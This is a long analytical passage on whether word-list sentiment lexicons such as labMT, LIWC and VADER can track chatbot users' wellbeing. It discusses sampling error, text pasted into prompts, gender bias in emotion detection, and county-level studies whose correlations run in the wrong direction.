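*Basic usage script for dictionary-based sentiment analysis*, by labMT's developers, recommends comparing texts of at least 10,000 words. Their *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) used windows of that length to trace the emotional course of novels. Reagan and colleagues tested the rule by pooling random reviews of the same kind. labMT sorted the pools with 90% accuracy once each contained 15 reviews, or about 9,750 words. Hu and Liu's list needed 4,550 words, and ANEW needed 65,000.

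At 40 words a message, 9,750 words is about 240 messages. Almost any operator collects that many in a day, but few users write that many in a week.

The test was easier than monitoring because each pool was entirely positive or entirely negative, whereas a real day's log is a mixture. If the share of positive reviews in a mixed log rose from 50% to 55%, labMT's average would rise by only 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.0085 points, a twentieth of the gap in the test. Detecting that rise with the same accuracy would take a standard error 20 times smaller, and so about 400 times as many words, or 3.9 million. A large chatbot service would still have enough words, but a small one might have to average over months.

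### Words arrive in clusters

The figure of 0.015 is too optimistic because words are not independent draws. Someone who writes "cancer" once will probably write it again a few lines later, and one person's habits recur in all of that person's conversations. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of scored words per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between the ratings of two words from the same conversation. The standard error becomes s√(D/n).

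If 10,000 scored words come from 50 conversations of 200 words each, and the scores within a conversation have a correlation of 0.05, then D is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, and the words carry as much information as 913 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.015 to 0.050. Longer conversations would barely help, because with 50 conversations the standard error can't fall below 1.5 × √(0.05/50), or 0.047. The operator needs more conversations, and more users if the same few people wrote most of them.

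The film reviews give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Correctly sorting 90% of the 9,750-word pools with a cutoff midway between 5.82 and 5.99 would require a standard error of about 0.066 in labMT's scores, assuming a normal distribution. If the words were independent, the standard error would be only 0.030, even if the neutral band removed three-quarters of them. So the actual error was probably at least twice what the simple formula gives. An operator can estimate the real error by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole users from the logs and measuring how much the average varies.

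### Daily averages against human labels

The most encouraging results for lexicons come from Teodorescu and Mohammad's *Evaluating Emotion Arcs Across Languages* (2023). They used 18 sets of tweets, text messages, reviews and other short texts in nine languages, all labeled for valence by human readers. They arranged the texts in a sequence, averaged the human labels over a moving window, and checked whether averages from the NRC lexicon rose and fell with the human averages.

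For single English tweets, the correlation was modest, roughly 0.5 to 0.6. With 50 texts per window, many of the correlations were above 0.9, and with 100 or more they were in the high 0.90s. The correlation rose even more with translated lexicons. For most of the six African languages tested, it went from between 0.1 and 0.2 for single tweets to the mid-0.90s with 200 tweets per window.

The order of the texts explains much of this. For the main tests, Teodorescu and Mohammad sorted the texts by their human labels, from most negative to most positive. Neighbouring windows were therefore similar, and distant windows differed as much as the data allowed, which is far more than days in a chatbot log differ.

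Averaging improves a correlation only when the windows truly differ. If the texts were in random order, every window would have nearly the same true average, and the correlation between window averages would be about the same as for single texts, however large the windows. A simple model shows how the two influences combine. Let r be the correlation for single messages, n the number of messages per day, and v the standard deviation of true daily tone divided by the standard deviation of tone among messages within a day. If the lexicon's errors are independent from one message to the next, the correlation between daily averages is

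R = 1 / √(1 + A/(1 + nv²)), where A = (1 − r²)/r²

Suppose r = 0.5. If tone varies a lot from day to day (v = 0.5), 100 messages a day give R = 0.95. If it varies very little (v = 0.01), 100 messages a day give R = 0.50, the same as for single messages, and a million give 0.99. On this model, a very large service could track even small changes in expressed tone with a mediocre lexicon.

Teodorescu and Mohammad also tried a less regular sequence, with 200 peaks and 200 troughs of varying height and width. The correlation fell somewhat but stayed above 0.9 with 100 tweets per window. This makes the result more convincing, although they built the sequence to contain large swings.

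Other researchers have applied the finding to smaller samples of text than it covers. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) cites accuracies of 0.9 or more for windows of 100 instances (tweets or sentences), but computes emotion scores over windows of 100 and 500 words. A hundred words is only a few tweets. The paper sensibly recommends adapting a lexicon to its subject by changing the entries for words that have a special sense in that subject.

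### Errors that averaging keeps

In one test, Teodorescu and Mohammad simulated a classifier that chose the right label out of seven 60% of the time and a random wrong label otherwise. Its averages matched the human ones almost perfectly in large windows because its mistakes were random. A lexicon makes the same mistake with "rest" every time, so adding more text makes the average more precise without correcting the error.

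Twitter provides a clear example. Reagan and colleagues applied all six lexicons to the same sample, a tenth of public tweets from September 2008 to April 2015, and compared 2014 with the whole period:

| Lexicon | All years | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| labMT | 6.10 | 6.03 | lower |
| Warriner list | 6.34 | 6.27 | lower |
| LIWC | 0.41 | 0.33 | lower |
| ANEW | 6.63 | 6.68 | higher |
| MPQA | 0.24 | 0.26 | higher |
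| Hu and Liu | 0.18 | 0.18 | none |

With this much text, sampling error can hardly explain the disagreement. The lexicons count different words, and people's use of those words changed in different ways. LIWC scores rose until 2012 and then fell, while MPQA scores did the reverse. Word shifts traced MPQA's odd behaviour to its broad stems and LIWC's to its poor coverage. Without an independent measure of the mood on Twitter, the comparison can't show which lexicon was right. An operator should therefore check whether a trend appears with more than one word list.

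Errors can also depend on who is writing. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people tag each post with their own mood. An error meant that a program called a post positive when its writer had chosen a negative mood, or vice versa. Error rates were significantly higher for men in all 18 combinations of program and mood (positive or negative), and the language models tested had the same bias.

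Suppose a program misses 30% of women's negative posts and 37% of men's. A group of women would then seem to write 11% more negative posts than an equally unhappy group of men (0.70/0.63 − 1 = 11%). Smirnov and colleagues found a gap of more than 10% in 48% of the combinations of program and mood they tried, and gaps of up to about 50% in the worst cases. These figures compare all-female with all-male groups. If men's share of the posts in the example rose from 50% to 60%, the detected rate would fall by only about 1%, but that is still much larger than the random error in a big service's average.

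Human readers have the same problem. When Smirnov and colleagues reanalysed 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, they found that 27.8% of readers' emotion labels were wrong for men's texts, compared with 23.6% for women's. A program that agreed perfectly with human readers would have the same bias, and a benchmark based on their labels would not reveal it. Part of the gap may exist because men put less of what they feel into words, rather than because readers misread them.

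### Word lists and trained models

Reagan and colleagues accept that a model trained on enough text of the right kind will outperform a lexicon on that kind of text. They argue for lexicons because researchers can see why a score changed, correct it, and apply the same method to any collection of text without labelled examples. They call it "indefensible" to use a lexicon without looking at how individual words contribute to the score.

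The researchers compared the lexicons with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that learns how often each word occurs in positive and negative examples. After training on a tenth of the film reviews, it classified 75.7% of the remaining individual reviews correctly. However, its most informative words included "shrek", "truman" and "godzilla", so it had partly learned which films people liked. When they applied it to the *New York Times*, it ranked the Television section happiest after one round of training and least happy after another. It also did worse on very large pools of reviews, labelling even the negative pools as positive once they contained more than 500 reviews.

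A word list is also easy to adjust and rerun because the formula needs only word counts. An operator could store a daily count of every word, delete the conversations, and later recompute years of scores with a different band or a corrected rating. Reagan and colleagues did much the same with Twitter, reducing each day's tweets, which contained about eight million distinct words, to word counts for every 15 minutes.

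Naive Bayes is a poor guide to current language models, which can label a text without training on the collection it comes from and handle "not happy" far better than an average can. Even in 2023, Teodorescu and Mohammad reported that labels from RoBERTa, a neural language model, had a correlation of 0.958 with human labels for single English tweets, far above the lexicon's. In windows of 300 tweets, RoBERTa's correlation rose to 0.997, but the lexicon's was nearly as high.

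More recent comparisons are less favourable to word lists. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) measured rhetorical stance in the same texts with a keyword lexicon and a large language model, and found systematic error in the lexicon's results that a larger sample would not remove. It also cites evidence that a text's length and formality affect the output of older neural classifiers, so learned models can have systematic errors too.

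Hand-written rules can correct some of a lexicon's mistakes. *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse* (2026) checked a language model's labels against an independent lexicon, which moves "not strong" into a category for decline and destruction. But the lexicon's developers built and validated it on talk about finance and geopolitics, and it has 97 negative patterns and only 33 positive ones. An operator who wanted such rules for chatbot messages would have to write and test a new set.

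## Why the words in a prompt may not express the user's emotion

The third premise, that the tone of the text is the user's own, is much weaker for chatbots than for Twitter. People on social media often write about their own lives, but many words in a message to a chatbot come from someone else or have nothing to do with the user's feelings.

### Where the words come from

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the same study, classes 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. The last group includes play as well as personal reflection, so probably fewer than 11% of messages are mainly about the user's own thoughts or feelings. (People also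 reveal feelings while asking for something, so more than 11% of messages may contain some emotion.)

These invented messages show how the other words can mislead a word count:

| Source of the words | Invented message | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted document | "Summarise this", then an insurer's letter refusing a claim | The insurer's tone counts as the user's |
| Code or error log | "Fix this", then forty lines containing "fatal error" | A routine bug looks like misery |
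| Topic vocabulary | "How many soldiers died at the Somme?" | A history student looks distressed |
| Fiction or roleplay | "Continue the scene where the queen poisons her brother" | A contented hobby writer looks disturbed |
| Text for someone else | "Write a joyful retirement card for my boss, who loves golf" | A resentful employee looks cheerful |
| Politeness formula | "Please convert this to CSV, thanks!" | A habit looks like a good mood |
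| One-word command | "Continue" | One word, or none, stands for the user's mood |

Pasted documents may well supply the most words, since one report can contain more words than a hundred typed questions. In two-thirds of writing tasks, users supply a text for the model to edit, critique or translate, according to *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University. Pasted logs also repeat the same words. Suppose a user writes "I love this library" above a log in which "negative" appears nine times. labMT rates "love" 8.42 and "negative" 2.42, so the one "love" and nine "negative"s average (8.42 + 9 × 2.42)/10 = 3.02.

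Fiction is also common, at least in WildChat, the Allen Institute for AI's public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. *Washington Post* reporters classed 21% of a random sample of 458 WildChat queries as creative writing and roleplay (Willison, 2024, *What do people really ask chatbots?*). *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) used a language model to classify WildChat's English prompts of at least 20 words, and found that 275,635 (10.8%) were story prompts. Its figure may be lower partly because its definition is narrower. Of the story prompts, 43.5% were explicit, sexually or otherwise, compared with 8.5% of WildChat as a whole. An office assistant would probably receive far fewer story prompts, so the size of the error depends on the product.

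Users choose their topic vocabulary, unlike the words in text they paste. A law student who asks about sentences for murder types "murder", and raters are right that it is an unpleasant word, but it is a mistake to treat the unpleasantness of the subject as the tone of the question. One-word commands contain too little text to show the user's emotion. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment*, advises against drawing any conclusion about a single sentence from the ratings of its words.

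### How much of a prompt could carry the user's tone

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Show or Tell?*, split WildChat prompts into parts. They started with 317,373 opening messages, removed simple factual questions and near-duplicates, and kept 211,414 requests from 18,964 users. Each word in a request belongs to exactly one of four parts:

- **Request:** the task that the user wants done.
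- **Context:** supporting material, including any text that the model should work on.
- **Role:** a job or character that the user assigns to the model.
- **Expression:** the remaining words, which are general phrases for delivering a request.

Two language models learned to apply these labels, and a human annotator settled the cases where they disagreed. Over three rounds of training, their agreement rose from 57% to 79% and then to 87%. The smaller model then labelled the whole collection, so some of the labels are certainly wrong.

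Expression made up a smaller share of these prompts than of requests that people made to each other on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Zhu and colleagues still found this difference when they compared only the prompts with conversational wording. Many prompts, such as "Write an article about jogging," contain only a request and no expression.

The share of expression words varies a lot, even between the two examples that illustrate the scheme. In one, the user asks for a two-page summary of a pasted research paper and adds a formatting instruction. The prompt has no words of expression. In the other, the user chats about an old family document and asks for a translation. Expression makes up 16 of the 52 words, or 31%, but these are phrases like "So I'd like you to", which show the user's politeness more than their mood.

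Expression in this sense is therefore a poor substitute for emotional expression. Suppose someone writes, "My dad died on Sunday. Write a short notice for the parish newsletter." The first sentence counts as context and the second as a request. An operator who scored only expression would discard the one sentence about the user's life, but keeping all context would also keep every pasted contract and error log, since those are context under the scheme too.

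A rough estimate of the share of words that are the user's own has to count them in every message. Suppose that 11 of 100 messages are expressing, and that each contains 40 words, all in the user's own voice. The other 89 average 150 words, of which 15 are in the user's own voice and the rest are task content or pasted text. The user's own words then come to 11 × 40 + 89 × 15 = 1,775 out of 13,790, or about 13%. If the other messages average only 50 words, still with 15 in the user's own voice, the share rises to 36%. These message lengths are invented, but the comparison shows that the share depends heavily on the amount of task content and pasted text.

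This share limits how much the average can respond to users. Let q be the share of scored words that are in the user's own voice, O the average rating of those words, and P the average rating of all the others. The daily score is then

S = qO + (1 − q)P

With q = 0.13, S drops by only 0.013 points when the tone of users' own words drops by 0.1 points. It would drop by the same amount if the tone of the other text dropped by 0.015 points.

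### Emotion without emotional words, and the reverse

Even the user's own words can convey strong emotion without naming it. For *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, wrote 192 short scenes that each convey one of eight strong emotions, such as rage, grief or amazement, without using the word for it or a close synonym. Each scene has a neutral twin with the same characters and setting and roughly the same length. In one scene, a father discovers that his daughter's college fund has been secretly emptied by his brother. In its twin, the fund has grown by 4% and the father updates a spreadsheet.

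VADER, the word-based program for social media posts, appeared to detect some of the emotion, but it reacted about as strongly to technical descriptions that contain none. Keeman's test statistics imply that if one emotional scene and one neutral scene are drawn at random, VADER gives the emotional one the lower score about 69% of the time. The set also includes 48 vivid, unemotional descriptions of subjects such as metalworking and navigation. VADER scored these below the neutral scenes about 68% of the time, partly because of words like "error" and "block".

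The median scores for individual emotions, on VADER's scale from −1 to 1, make the problem clearer:

| Emotion in the scene | Median VADER score |
|---|---|
| Amazement | −0.450 |
| Admiration | −0.190 |
| Rage | +0.044 |
| Grief | +0.058 |
| Loathing | +0.070 |

The pleasant emotions scored below the unpleasant ones. The strongly rated words that VADER found described events and objects, and none of them named an emotion. The most frequent included "hand", "block", "clean", "wrong", "death" and "approved". A scene of amazement in a hospital may mention death before the patient recovers, and a scene of rage may be about a payment that somebody approved. VADER scored such words without accounting for what they meant to the people in the story.

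These results probably exaggerate how badly word lists do on ordinary writing. Keeman checked the scenes with VADER while writing them and rewrote those it flagged, so the set excludes much of what VADER can detect. The scenes are also in the third person, and upset users often say that they are upset. The test shows that both kinds of error can occur, and can even reverse the order of emotions, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in a chat log.

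The emotion could be detected from the text. When an emotional scene was randomly paired with a neutral one, a small neural classifier that uses context rated the emotional scene as more emotional about 73% of the time. But it named the right emotion in only 5.2% of scenes, compared with 82.5% of texts that contained emotion words. In earlier work with a smaller set of the scenes, Keeman trained detectors on the internal activations of six language models, and the detectors separated emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly.

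A prompt may contain even less evidence of emotion than one of these scenes. The father might ask, "Can a co-signer empty a college savings account without telling me?" A careful reader would suspect that something had gone wrong, but the words scored one by one would give almost no sign of it. If he asked only how to download a bank statement, no reader could detect his anger.

The daily average happiness score may barely move while many users are in trouble if they don't use emotional words. It can also move when nobody feels any different, because prompts can contain emotional words that don't express the user's own emotion.

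### What cleaning the text can fix

The obvious first fix is to remove code and quotations. Code is fairly easy to recognise when users put it between code markers, but prose pasted without quotation marks is much harder. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 language models a pasted text to edit, followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user. The models often mistook the remark for part of the text. For instance, DeepSeek V4 Pro worked into the question it was editing a remark about barely sleeping, which is the kind of sentence a wellbeing monitor would need to keep.

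The share of remarks that ended up in the edited text ranged from 7.7% to 66.7% across models. A blank line before the remark didn't significantly help any of them. Explicit markers around the pasted text helped 19 of the 20 models, and cut the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 19.0% to 2.0%. Four of the strongest models put 86% to 98% of casual remarks into the edited text after short prose passages, but at most 2% after code. This was an editing test, and a model explicitly told to find where the pasted text ends might do better, but an operator shouldn't assume that a language model can reliably remove pasted prose.

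A better solution is for the chat interface to record which text the user pasted. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has marked longer pastes in its VS Code chat box since September 2026. Panthi and colleagues point out that messages from dictation, agents and other programs have no such record, and WildChat has no labels for pasted text either. A paste can also be the user's own writing, such as a diary entry or a message to an estranged sister, and removing it would delete the most emotional text in the log. The operator has to remove pastes before reducing conversations to word counts, because a count doesn't show who wrote a word. This weakens the privacy advantage of storing only counts.

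Scoring only sentences with "I", "me" or "my" would exclude most pasted logs and contracts. But it would keep "I am thrilled to apply for this position" from a cover letter and "I draw my sword" from a roleplay, and it would miss "worst week ever". If one message in ten contains such a sentence, the standard error also rises by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. A large service can tolerate that, but it can't easily correct for the near absence of people who write terse commands, whose mood may differ from that of people who chat.

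Splitting the log by task type deals more directly with fiction and text written for other people. An operator could plot coding, homework and personal advice separately, or drop stories altogether. Anthropic's study of support conversations did something similar and kept about 3% of the conversations it began with. That 3% may be poor evidence of everyone else's mood. The operator also needs a classifier to sort the conversations, which will make mistakes, and once a language model is reading every conversation, a word list no longer saves much money. Sorting also leaves errors within each type, since a frightened patient and a pharmacology student may both end up under health.

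An operator can also drop words whose usual sense doesn't fit chat logs, as Mohammad recommends. A word shift shows which of these words affect the score most. "Error" and "block" are good candidates because few people use them to describe their feelings to a chatbot. "Cancer" is harder, because a word list has to keep or drop it for everyone. Dropping it would correct the score of a nurse's question, but would also leave the word out of the score for a message from someone who has just been diagnosed.

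Comparing users with their own earlier messages would remove many stable differences between people. A nurse who asks about cancer every week would have a low baseline, so one more such question wouldn't look like bad news. But the operator would have to keep a history for each person, which intrudes much more on privacy than a daily total. Many users also write too little for a baseline. In the WildChat data of Zhu and colleagues, only 2,092 of the 18,964 users (11%) had at least ten conversations over more than 14 days, and they wrote 28% of the requests.

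These long-term users usually made a first request that contained only a task or two, but many were adding context by their twentieth. A user's score may therefore drift because they write more background. The operator could start each baseline after the first twenty requests, but this would leave out even more people. A personal baseline also can't show why a topic has changed. Someone who suddenly asks about chemotherapy may have fallen ill or taken a job on a cancer ward.

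### Which errors cancel when tracking change

Constant errors drop out when an operator subtracts one day's score from another. For small changes, the formula for S gives

ΔS ≈ qΔO + (1 − q)ΔP + (O − P)Δq

where Δ means the change between the two days. Only the first term depends on the user's own words. The second comes from a change in the tone of everything else, and the third from a change in how much of the text is the user's own.

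Subtraction cancels constant errors, including the usual effect of misread words such as "rest", a steady flow of error logs or murder stories, and a fixed template that an app adds to every request. It doesn't remove the dilution, so the measured change in users' tone is still only q times its true size. It also doesn't recover the emotion missed in calm-sounding prompts.

Other errors vary with events and changes to the product. Suppose a war begins and people ask about it, so that P falls by 0.02 points. With q = 0.13, the daily score falls by 0.87 × 0.02 = 0.017 points, as much as if the score of users' own words had fallen by 0.13 points. Or suppose a larger message limit leads users to paste longer texts, and q falls from 0.13 to 0.10. If the users' own words average 5.6 and the rest 5.9, the daily score rises by 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 points, although neither average has changed. Exam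 season, a popular roleplay character or a software release that produces new error messages could have similar effects. The mix of tasks also shifts over the years.

The way people phrase requests also changes, though more slowly. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among prompts that asked for something, the share with politeness or other social markers fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. Prompts that contained only raw material, with no instruction, rose from 38 to 75, and sentence fragments rose from 42 to 89. Purely social messages, such as greetings and thanks, fell from 23 to 16, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

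The drop in politeness alone could look like a decline in mood. Suppose a polite word is rated 7 and appears in a message with 20 scored words that otherwise average 5.9. If 5.3% of messages lose such a word, the overall average falls by about 0.053 × (7 − 5.9)/20, or 0.003 points. This drop is small, but it is about six times the standard error in the earlier example of a million messages.

Šekrst and Karlić can't tell whether individual users became terser or terser people joined. The daily average falls in either case. Comparing each user with their own past would remove the effect of new arrivals, but the score would still drop for anyone who had stopped typing "please". The conversations may also be unrepresentative, because people may choose to share unusual ones.

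## What comparisons with surveys found on social media

The last two premises are that people's words track their feelings and that the average over everyone's words tracks a population's wellbeing. Facebook and Twitter are better places to test them than chat logs, because pasted documents and instructions distort word scores less there. Since 2010, researchers have checked word scores against surveys of individual users, cities and counties, and whole countries over time. Some correlations are high, but others have the wrong sign.

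### Individual users

In 2010, Kramer counted LIWC's positive and negative words in the posts of 100 million Facebook users and combined the two counts into a happiness index. Kjell and colleagues report that users' index scores correlated only weakly with their answers on a life satisfaction scale, and that a later study of more than 24,000 users found the same.

Studies of depression and anxiety are smaller and less consistent. *Sharing feelings online* (Settanni and Marengo, 2015) found that, among 201 adults in northern Italy, those with more depression and anxiety expressed negative emotions more often on Facebook. *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* (2018) found no significant relation between the depression scores of 29 Facebook users and their average use of positive or negative emotion words. With so few people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be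 significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. It also found that the share of negative words varied more from post to post among people with more symptoms (r ≈ 0.44).

An average hides that kind of variation, and it also hides how many different emotion words a person uses. Someone who keeps writing "sad" could get the same average as someone who moves between "sad", "ashamed" and "furious". *Natural emotion vocabularies as windows on distress and well-being* (Vine, Boyd and Pennebaker, 2020) analysed essays by 1,567 students and blogs by more than 35,000 people, and found that people who used a wider range of negative emotion words tended to be more distressed.

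Jaidka and colleagues tested labMT itself on individuals in their 2020 study. They put Gallup's wellbeing questions to 2,321 US Facebook users who had each written at least 100 posts, and correlated the answers with several scores:

| Score from a user's posts | Life satisfaction | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive words | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LIWC negative words | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| ANEW | 0.09 | 0.08 |
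| labMT | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Affect model trained on posts that people had rated | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Model trained on users' own survey answers | 0.26 | 0.15 |

labMT was the only one of these that didn't even lean in the expected direction. Its 95% confidence interval for life satisfaction runs from −0.06 to 0.02. Even at the top of that range, labMT would put two randomly chosen users in the right order only about 51% of the time.

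LIWC's negative words tracked life satisfaction as well as the model trained on survey answers did, though each accounted for only about 7% of the differences between users. One plausible reason is that people post good news and birthday wishes whatever their mood, so their complaints are better evidence of how they feel. If so, labMT loses information by averaging pleasant and unpleasant words together.

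Jaidka and colleagues describe earlier results with word lists as inconsistent, and cite work on Facebook posts and on everyday speech, which might seem less staged. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, students at the University of Texas at Austin answered three short questionnaires a day for three weeks in 2018 and made a brief phone recording after each. The recordings contained information about the feelings that students reported, but they also included tone of voice, which a word list can't use.

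### Asking people directly

Word lists do much better when people are describing how they feel. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) used answers from 145 adults to questions such as "Over the last two weeks, have you been depressed or not?", and 122 of them took part again two weeks later. People answered by picking words from a list, writing words or phrases, or writing a paragraph. They also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and worry.

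The researchers compared VADER with semantic projection, which uses a language model's embeddings to place a text on a line between opposites such as "happy" and "sad". For single words and short phrases, VADER did about as well as projection, which reached correlations of up to 0.87 with depression scores. For paragraphs, VADER's correlations were lower by 0.22 to 0.28. The published figures imply that they were still about 0.57 and 0.48 with the two depression questionnaires, and just over 0.4 with those for anxiety and worry. (These numbers are slightly higher than the raw correlations because the researchers corrected for error in the questionnaires.)

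The comparison also gave projection an advantage. For paragraphs, Luongo and colleagues took the best result from several versions of projection, including some that scored each sentence separately, but ran VADER only on the whole text. Among the versions of projection that also scored the whole text, the best correlation with one depression questionnaire was 0.59, barely above VADER's 0.57.

The two studies used different lexicons (VADER and labMT) and different participants, but the large gap between their results most likely comes from the writing prompt. Everyone in the 2026 study wrote about their own mood during the same two weeks that the questionnaires covered, while Facebook users chose their own topics. The link between words and feelings therefore depends a lot on why someone is writing, and an operator can infer little about ordinary messages from a good result with prompted diaries.

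### Moods that programs miss in men

Another test uses posts that writers have labelled with their own mood. Smirnov and colleagues found that programs misread men's posts on TalkLife more often than women's. Before looking at the data, they had thought the bias could go either way, because programs often do worse on women, whom training data underrepresents, but men report more difficulty describing their feelings. The error rate was not significantly higher for women in any combination of program and mood.

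The size of the gap depends on the mood. Suppose that equal shares of an all-female and an all-male group feel a given emotion. Averaged over the programs, the women would appear to express it more often by these amounts:

| Mood the writer chose | Apparent excess among women |
|---|---|
| Excited | 24% |
| Furious | 17% |
| Lonely | 16% |
| Anxious | 12% |
| Sad | 9% |
| Angry | 5% |
| Annoyed | 4% |

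Loneliness is one of the most important states for a wellbeing monitor to detect, and it has one of the largest gaps. Smirnov and colleagues cite a 20% rise in anxiety on social media after the election of a prime minister in Spain. A modest change in men's share of the posts, as in the earlier example, would have a much smaller effect than that.

The study included VADER, LIWC, an NRC word list and nine language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, but not labMT. All these types of program had the bias, so there is little reason to expect labMT to be free of it.

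### Counties with happier words and less satisfied residents

An operator could accept a weak correlation for individuals if averaging over many people produced a strong one. Jaidka and colleagues tested whether it did for US counties. They kept the 1,208 counties that had at least 300 Gallup respondents and at least 100 Twitter users with 30 or more tweets each. This left 1.29 billion tweets from 5.7 million users. The tweets and interviews dated from 2009 to 2015. Gallup had asked people to place their life on a ladder from 0 to 10 and to say whether they had felt happiness, worry or sadness during a lot of the previous day.

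| Score from a county's tweets | Life satisfaction | Happiness yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| labMT | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| LIWC positive words | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| LIWC negative words | −0.32 | −0.27 |
| ANEW | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Warriner list | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Swiss Chocolate, a trained sentiment model (positive score) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model trained on individuals' life satisfaction | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Model trained on the county surveys | 0.62 | 0.51 |

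The last model was trained on 90% of the counties and tested on the other 10%, in ten rounds. Its predictions correlated with the answers to the four survey questions at 0.51 to 0.64. So the tweets did contain information about wellbeing, but labMT's score correlated with wellbeing in the wrong direction.

An unrepresentative sample doesn't explain the result. When the researchers reweighted Twitter users to match the census on age, gender, income and education, labMT's correlation with life satisfaction was −0.29. When they adjusted for differences between states and regions, it was −0.25.

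This error isn't inevitable with word lists either. The Warriner list's correlation had the right sign, and LIWC's negative words were less common in more satisfied counties, as expected. The errors came mostly from words that raters had found pleasant.

### Why "love" goes with lower satisfaction

Counties differ very little in wellbeing. Their average life satisfaction was 6.97 on the ladder, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Small regional differences in how often people use very common words can therefore outweigh any effect of how people feel.

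"Lol", "love" and "good" were among the most common positive words, and people used them more in less satisfied counties. "Lol" can mark irony, flirting or sympathy as well as amusement. The same was true of "me", which labMT's raters had found pleasant, and of "like", which is often just a preposition. The correlations nearly vanish when the researchers control for a county's income and education:

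| Word | Correlation with life satisfaction | After controlling for income and education |
|---|---|---|
| love | −0.34 | −0.03 |
| like | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| me | −0.28 | 0.04 |
| lol | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| good | −0.09 | 0.02 |

Unpleasant words such as "taxes", "mortgage" and "deadline" had the opposite problem, because they were more common in richer counties, where people are more likely to own homes and have office jobs. A county where many people mention mortgages is probably well off, even though each person who mentions one may well be complaining.

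Income and education could account for almost all of labMT's negative correlation with life satisfaction. labMT correlated at −0.43 with an index of income and education, and that index correlated at 0.59 with life satisfaction. If labMT were related to life satisfaction only through the index, the expected correlation would be −0.43 × 0.59 = −0.25, close to the observed −0.27. Controlling for the index nearly removes the negative correlation, leaving −0.03, but does not reveal a useful positive one. For happiness on the previous day, the correlation rises only to 0.09.

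The error analysis found no such pattern among individual Facebook users, so Jaidka and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between communities. An invented example shows how grouping people can reverse a relation. In both of two counties, happy residents score 0.05 points higher than unhappy ones. In the richer county, 80% of people are happy, and unhappy residents score 5.90. In the poorer one, 70% are happy, but everyone writes "lol" and "love" more often, so unhappy residents score 6.00. The averages are:

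- richer county: 5.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 5.940
- poorer county: 6.00 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 6.035

In both counties, happier people use happier words, but the less happy county has the higher score. More tweets would make the scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

Trained models also rely on wealth. After the same control for income and education, the correlation with life satisfaction fell from 0.39 to 0.11 for the model trained on individuals, and from 0.24 to 0.01 for Swiss Chocolate's positive score. Income and education alone predicted life satisfaction with a correlation of 0.59, nearly as well as the best language model (0.62), and adding language to them raised it only to 0.65. Language added more for the previous day's feelings, such as happiness, where income and education reached 0.35 and language 0.51. A model that mostly detects prosperity can map wellbeing quite well,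 but in a chatbot log its scores might improve whenever more prosperous users joined.

### Removing fifteen words

Jaidka and colleagues tried to improve labMT by removing "lol", "love", "good" and 12 pronouns, such as "me", "you" and "our". Its correlation with happiness rose from −0.07 to 0.16, and its correlation with life satisfaction rose from −0.27 to 0.01. The change made labMT a weak measure of happiness, and made it uninformative about life satisfaction rather than misleading. Among the Facebook users, the shortened list still had a correlation of 0.00 with both.

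The researchers chose these words after seeing how common words correlated with happiness in the same counties, so a fair test needs other data. They repeated the analysis in 373 counties with enough survey answers for shorter periods, including tweets from 2015 and 2016 that weren't in the original collection:

| Period | labMT and happiness | Without the 15 words |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2015 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
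| 2012–2013 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 2015–2016 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

With 373 counties, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.05, so neither correlation for 2015–2016 differs clearly from zero, and the repair no longer helped. The tweets were still informative, because a model trained on the language of 2012–2013 predicted happiness in 2015–2016 at 0.43. A word list that is corrected only once may therefore not remain valid for years.

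### Cities that seemed to agree

An earlier study by labMT's developers, *The Geography of Happiness* (Mitchell, Frank and colleagues, 2013), scored more than 10 million tweets sent in 2011 from 373 US urban areas. Average happiness scores ranged from 5.83 in Beaumont, Texas, to 6.26 in Napa, California. The scores correlated positively with Gallup's wellbeing index for cities (Spearman 0.33), whereas the correlation in the county study was negative. They also rose with household income and fell with poverty, while in the county study labMT scores were lower in richer places.

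Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of survey. Gallup's city index averages six parts, including physical health, healthy behaviour and access to basic necessities, so a score that tracks prosperity will tend to agree with it. Even in 2013, labMT scores across states correlated strongly with Gallup's index and with measures of health and violence, but not with a large survey of life satisfaction. Louisiana came last on labMT and first in that survey. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the survey dates from 2005 to 2008 and that Louisiana usually ranks low on similar lists, so the survey may have been the outlier.

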